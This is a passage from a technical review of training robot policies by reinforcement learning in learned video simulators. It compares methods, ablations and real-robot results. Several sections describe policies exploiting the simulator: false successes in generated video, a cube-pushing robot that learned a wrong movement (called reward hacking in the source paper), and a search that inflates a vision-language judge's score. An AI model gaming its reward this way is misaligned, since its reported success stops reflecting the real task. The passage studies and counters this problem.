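On the long tasks, where errors have the most time to build up, WMPO brought no improvement. When the starting policy was trained on all the demonstrations, its success rate was 88 percent. WMPO raised this to 92 percent and WoVR to 96 percent.

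The direct method looks weak mainly because 2,500 trajectories are few for it. *ReCal-VLA* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same starting policy directly in LIBERO for longer. The policy reached 67.7 percent with 38,400 trajectories per group of tasks and 77.2 percent with 76,800. Practice in generated video therefore saved WoVR roughly 36,000 trajectories, but training directly in LIBERO could still improve the policy further.

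An ablation on the Spatial and Object tasks separates the effects of the starting points and the refinement:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
| No refinement, 1,500 trajectories from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| No refinement, 2,500 trajectories from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| Refinement, but every rollout starts at the beginning | 79.7% |
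| Full WoVR | 82.5% |

A thousand more trajectories from the old policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand from the improved policy added 6.7. Starting near critical moments added 2.8 points. But most of the improvement came without the refinement, and even the unrefined version beat WMPO, which averaged 66.6 percent on these tasks with the same number of trajectories. The better video generator probably accounts for much of that lead.

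A larger classifier that graded progress from 0 to 10 sped up early learning, but the final success rate was about the same and rollouts were three times slower.

### Imagined success against true success

Jiang and colleagues also plot the policy's success rates in generated video and in LIBERO during training. Before the refinement, the rate in generated video could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind. The two rates agreed better afterwards.

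Chang and colleagues also plot imagined and true success on the Object tasks for a policy trained only in a video model. Imagined success rose to about 85 percent, while true success stalled at 68.8 percent. In their main results, the same method reached 77.6 percent after 300 training steps, so the gap may have narrowed by the end.

These two plots are the clearest sign that policies learn to exploit video simulators, although both use LIBERO in place of the real world. *World-VLA-Loop* also plots success during training for two tasks on a physical robot, but the curves come from inside the video model, and only the final figures come from the robot. The curves alone can't show whether a policy is improving or exploiting the model.

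### Other ways to handle false success

*World-VLA-Loop* trains its video model partly on near-successes, runs in which the robot almost completes the task but fails because of a small error in position. The model also predicts the reward from the same internal features that produce the frames, so training on rewards forces those features to distinguish success from failure. On two LIBERO tasks and a physical cup-placing task, the generated outcome matched the true one in 90 to 92 percent of cases. The match rate fell to between 54 and 66 percent without the near-successes, and to between 68 and 80 percent without the reward prediction. On the other physical task, pushing a cube, the full model's outcomes matched in 84 percent of cases.

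After the first round of training, the robot meant to push a cube into a dustpan had learned to move in front of the cube instead. The paper calls this reward hacking, but this report classes it as model exploitation because the paper attributes it to the video model getting such movements wrong. The researchers recorded the new policy's runs, retrained the video model on them and trained the policy again, which made the robot's movements more precise. They left out LIBERO's long tasks because the model's video became too blurred after about 300 frames.

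Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the video model alone and reduce the reward when the video looks unreliable. Their method is related to the uncertainty penalties in the previous section, but the penalty comes from a network trained on measured errors. For recorded movements, they compared generated frames with the real ones and taught the network to predict the mismatch, $H$, without seeing the real frames that followed. Its inputs are the generated frames, the movements, the current image and the first image of the rollout. The reward then becomes

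$$\tilde r = (1-\alpha H)\,r$$

On 50 short clips that people had labelled, the detector ranked an unreliable clip above a reliable one 94 percent of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so sharp pictures don't indicate a correct prediction.

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the penalty raised policy success from 69.2 to 77.2 percent on the Spatial tasks and from 49.6 to 52.2 percent on the Object tasks, but lowered it from 64.0 to 61.6 percent on the Goal tasks. With $\alpha = 1$, success on the Goal tasks reached 66.2 percent. One possible reason for the mixed results is the group formula. If a false success is the only success among eight rollouts, lowering its reward from 1 to 0.7 leaves its advantage at 2.65, because the formula divides by $\sigma$. The penalty helps when the group also contains a real success. With rewards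 of 1 and 0.7, the real success gets an advantage of 2.10 and the false one gets 1.30, whereas both would get 1.73 without the penalty.

*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches the video model for failures. The models it uses generate video from random noise and the robot's movements, and the same inputs always give the same video. The researchers describe a failure in words, such as "the coffee beans spill", and a vision-language model estimates how likely the video is to show that failure. They then adjust the noise to raise the estimate. A second objective keeps the noise statistically ordinary, because without it the search finds failures that could never happen.

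Given the movements from 100 recorded robot failures, the video model showed a failure in 94 percent of cases with this steering and 54 percent without it. Since all 100 were failures, the test doesn't measure how often steering makes a safe movement look dangerous. Such false alarms were rare in a separate experiment with a simple simulated car whose true dynamics were known. To improve a policy, Seo and colleagues retrained it on successful demonstrations, but gave a tenth of the usual weight to any that steering could turn into a failure in the video model.

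This is close to planning against the worst plausible model and has the same weakness, since the search can find only failures that the video model can generate. A driving model that had never trained on collisions could not produce one even with steering. Seo and colleagues also warn that the search can exploit the vision-language model, raising the score it gives without meaningfully changing the video.

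ReCal-VLA, the system of Chang and colleagues, keeps some real practice throughout training and uses it to decide how far to trust the video model. After each stage, it replays recorded real movements in the video model, which takes no extra robot time. For each rollout, let $b$ be its true advantage within its group and $a$ its advantage according to the video model. Then

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum ab}{\sum a^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sum ab}{\sum b^2}$$

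A low $\lambda$ means that the model predicts differences between rollouts that don't exist, and a low $\kappa$ means that it misses real ones. Suppose the model predicts one group of eight rollouts perfectly, shows a false success in a second group where every rollout failed, and shows only failures in a third where some rollouts succeeded. Each group with mixed outcomes adds 8 to the relevant sum of squares, so $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are both $8/16 = 0.5$. The system multiplies imagined advantages by $\lambda$ and collects more real rollouts in the next stage when $\kappa$ is low.

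On the Spatial tasks, $\lambda$ stayed below 0.5, which means that using the imagined advantages at full weight would be less accurate than setting them to zero. On the long tasks, $\kappa$ fell, and the system responded by taking 81 to 100 real trajectories per training step, compared with 45 to 58 on the Object tasks. The replay is limited because it uses movements that the policy chose while looking at real images, and the policy may choose different ones when it reacts to generated images.

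ReCal-VLA averaged 68.8 percent on LIBERO, compared with 61.2 percent for training in the video model alone. It used about 21,800 real trajectories per group of tasks, 43 percent fewer than the direct method needed to reach 67.7 percent. WoVR, from the same starting scores, reports 69.5 percent with 2,500 real trajectories. The two systems differ in other ways, but on this benchmark constant mixing has no clear advantage over one well-timed refinement.

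### Results on real robots

All five systems ran on physical robots, in tests of very different sizes.

| System and task | Runs per policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR, Franka arm, three tasks | 90 | 51% | 80% |
| WoVR, Piper arm, three tasks | 90 | 16% | 29% |
| *World-VLA-Loop*, placing a cup | 30 | 13% | 50% |
| *World-VLA-Loop*, pushing a cube | 30 | 27% | 53% |
| StressDream, handling tasks | 20 per task | 39% | 71% |
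| HaWMPO, G1 robot, two tasks | 40 | 67.5% | 80% |
| ReCal-VLA, folding a T-shirt, video only | 50 | 58% | 68% |
| ReCal-VLA, folding a T-shirt, with 44 robot runs | 50 | 58% | 84% |

WoVR's result on the Franka arm is the most convincing, since the gain of 29 points is far larger than the margin of error of about 13, and WMPO reached only 64.5 percent. Before training, the arm often dropped the bread too early or held on to it at the toaster, and training largely removed both faults. On the Piper, a cheaper arm with noisy position readings, the gain of 13 points barely exceeds the margin of error of 12, and the lead of 10 points over WMPO could be chance. A stronger starting policy, π0.5, improved from 34 to 57 percent on the same arm. To save effort, the researchers skipped the refinement step in all of these robot experiments and instead trained the video model on runs from several versions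 of the starting policy.

*World-VLA-Loop* reports large total gains over two rounds, but the second round added only four successes in 30 on each task, too few to show that retraining the video model helped. HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 robot runs, against 27 for its starting policy and 29 for a version of WoVR without the refinement. These differences are too small to rank the three, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They do, however, count a run as a success only if the object stays in place after the robot lets go, which a single-frame classifier can't check.

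The T-shirt experiment is the most informative about real practice. Training in the video model alone gained five successes in 50, which could be luck. Adding 44 robot runs brought success to 84 percent. A fixed half-and-half mixture with 80 robot runs also reached 84 percent, and 160 robot runs with no video reached 86 percent. Chang and colleagues trained each version only once.

### Learned simulator or physics engine

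The argument for learned simulators is that they can cover scenes that are hard to program. Duan and colleagues give the example of contact between objects, which video models can learn from large collections of recordings. Adding a task can also be quick. *World-VLA-Loop* needs at most about 100 recordings per task and four hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and nobody has to model the objects or measure their friction.

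An engine has other strengths. It computes contact from the positions of objects, so a gripper that misses the fruit normally leaves it on the table, however many successful grasps people have recorded. It also stores those positions, so a program can check directly whether the banana is on the plate, while a video simulator needs a classifier to do this. An engine's errors are also stable, so engineers who trace an exploit to a setting can correct it and keep the case as a permanent test.

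Physics engines are also faster. WoVR's generator produces 23 frames a second, which is little more than twice real time for robot recordings made at 10 frames a second. The simulator that Hwangbo and colleagues used for their walking robot ran about a thousand times faster than real time, though it didn't have to produce images.

Learned simulators should do best on cloth, since physics engines model it poorly, but so far the evidence is thin. WoVR raised towel folding on the Piper from 3 successes in 30 trials to 6, and the T-shirt policy that trained only on video gained little. The best model in WorldOracle is weakest at picking up fruit, which is fairly rigid and which an engine can represent reasonably well. The main experiments on the five systems also compare them with other learned simulators or with practice in the target environment, not with an engine built for the same physical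 task.

An engine is the safer place to start when someone can build the scene in it, and World Labs' policies for plugging in cables suggest that such scenes can now include some objects that are hard to simulate. If nobody can build the scene, a video model combined with a modest number of real runs looks better than a video model alone. The model's builders should keep every recorded failure and replay them all after each retraining, because retraining can bring back a false success that an earlier version had stopped showing.
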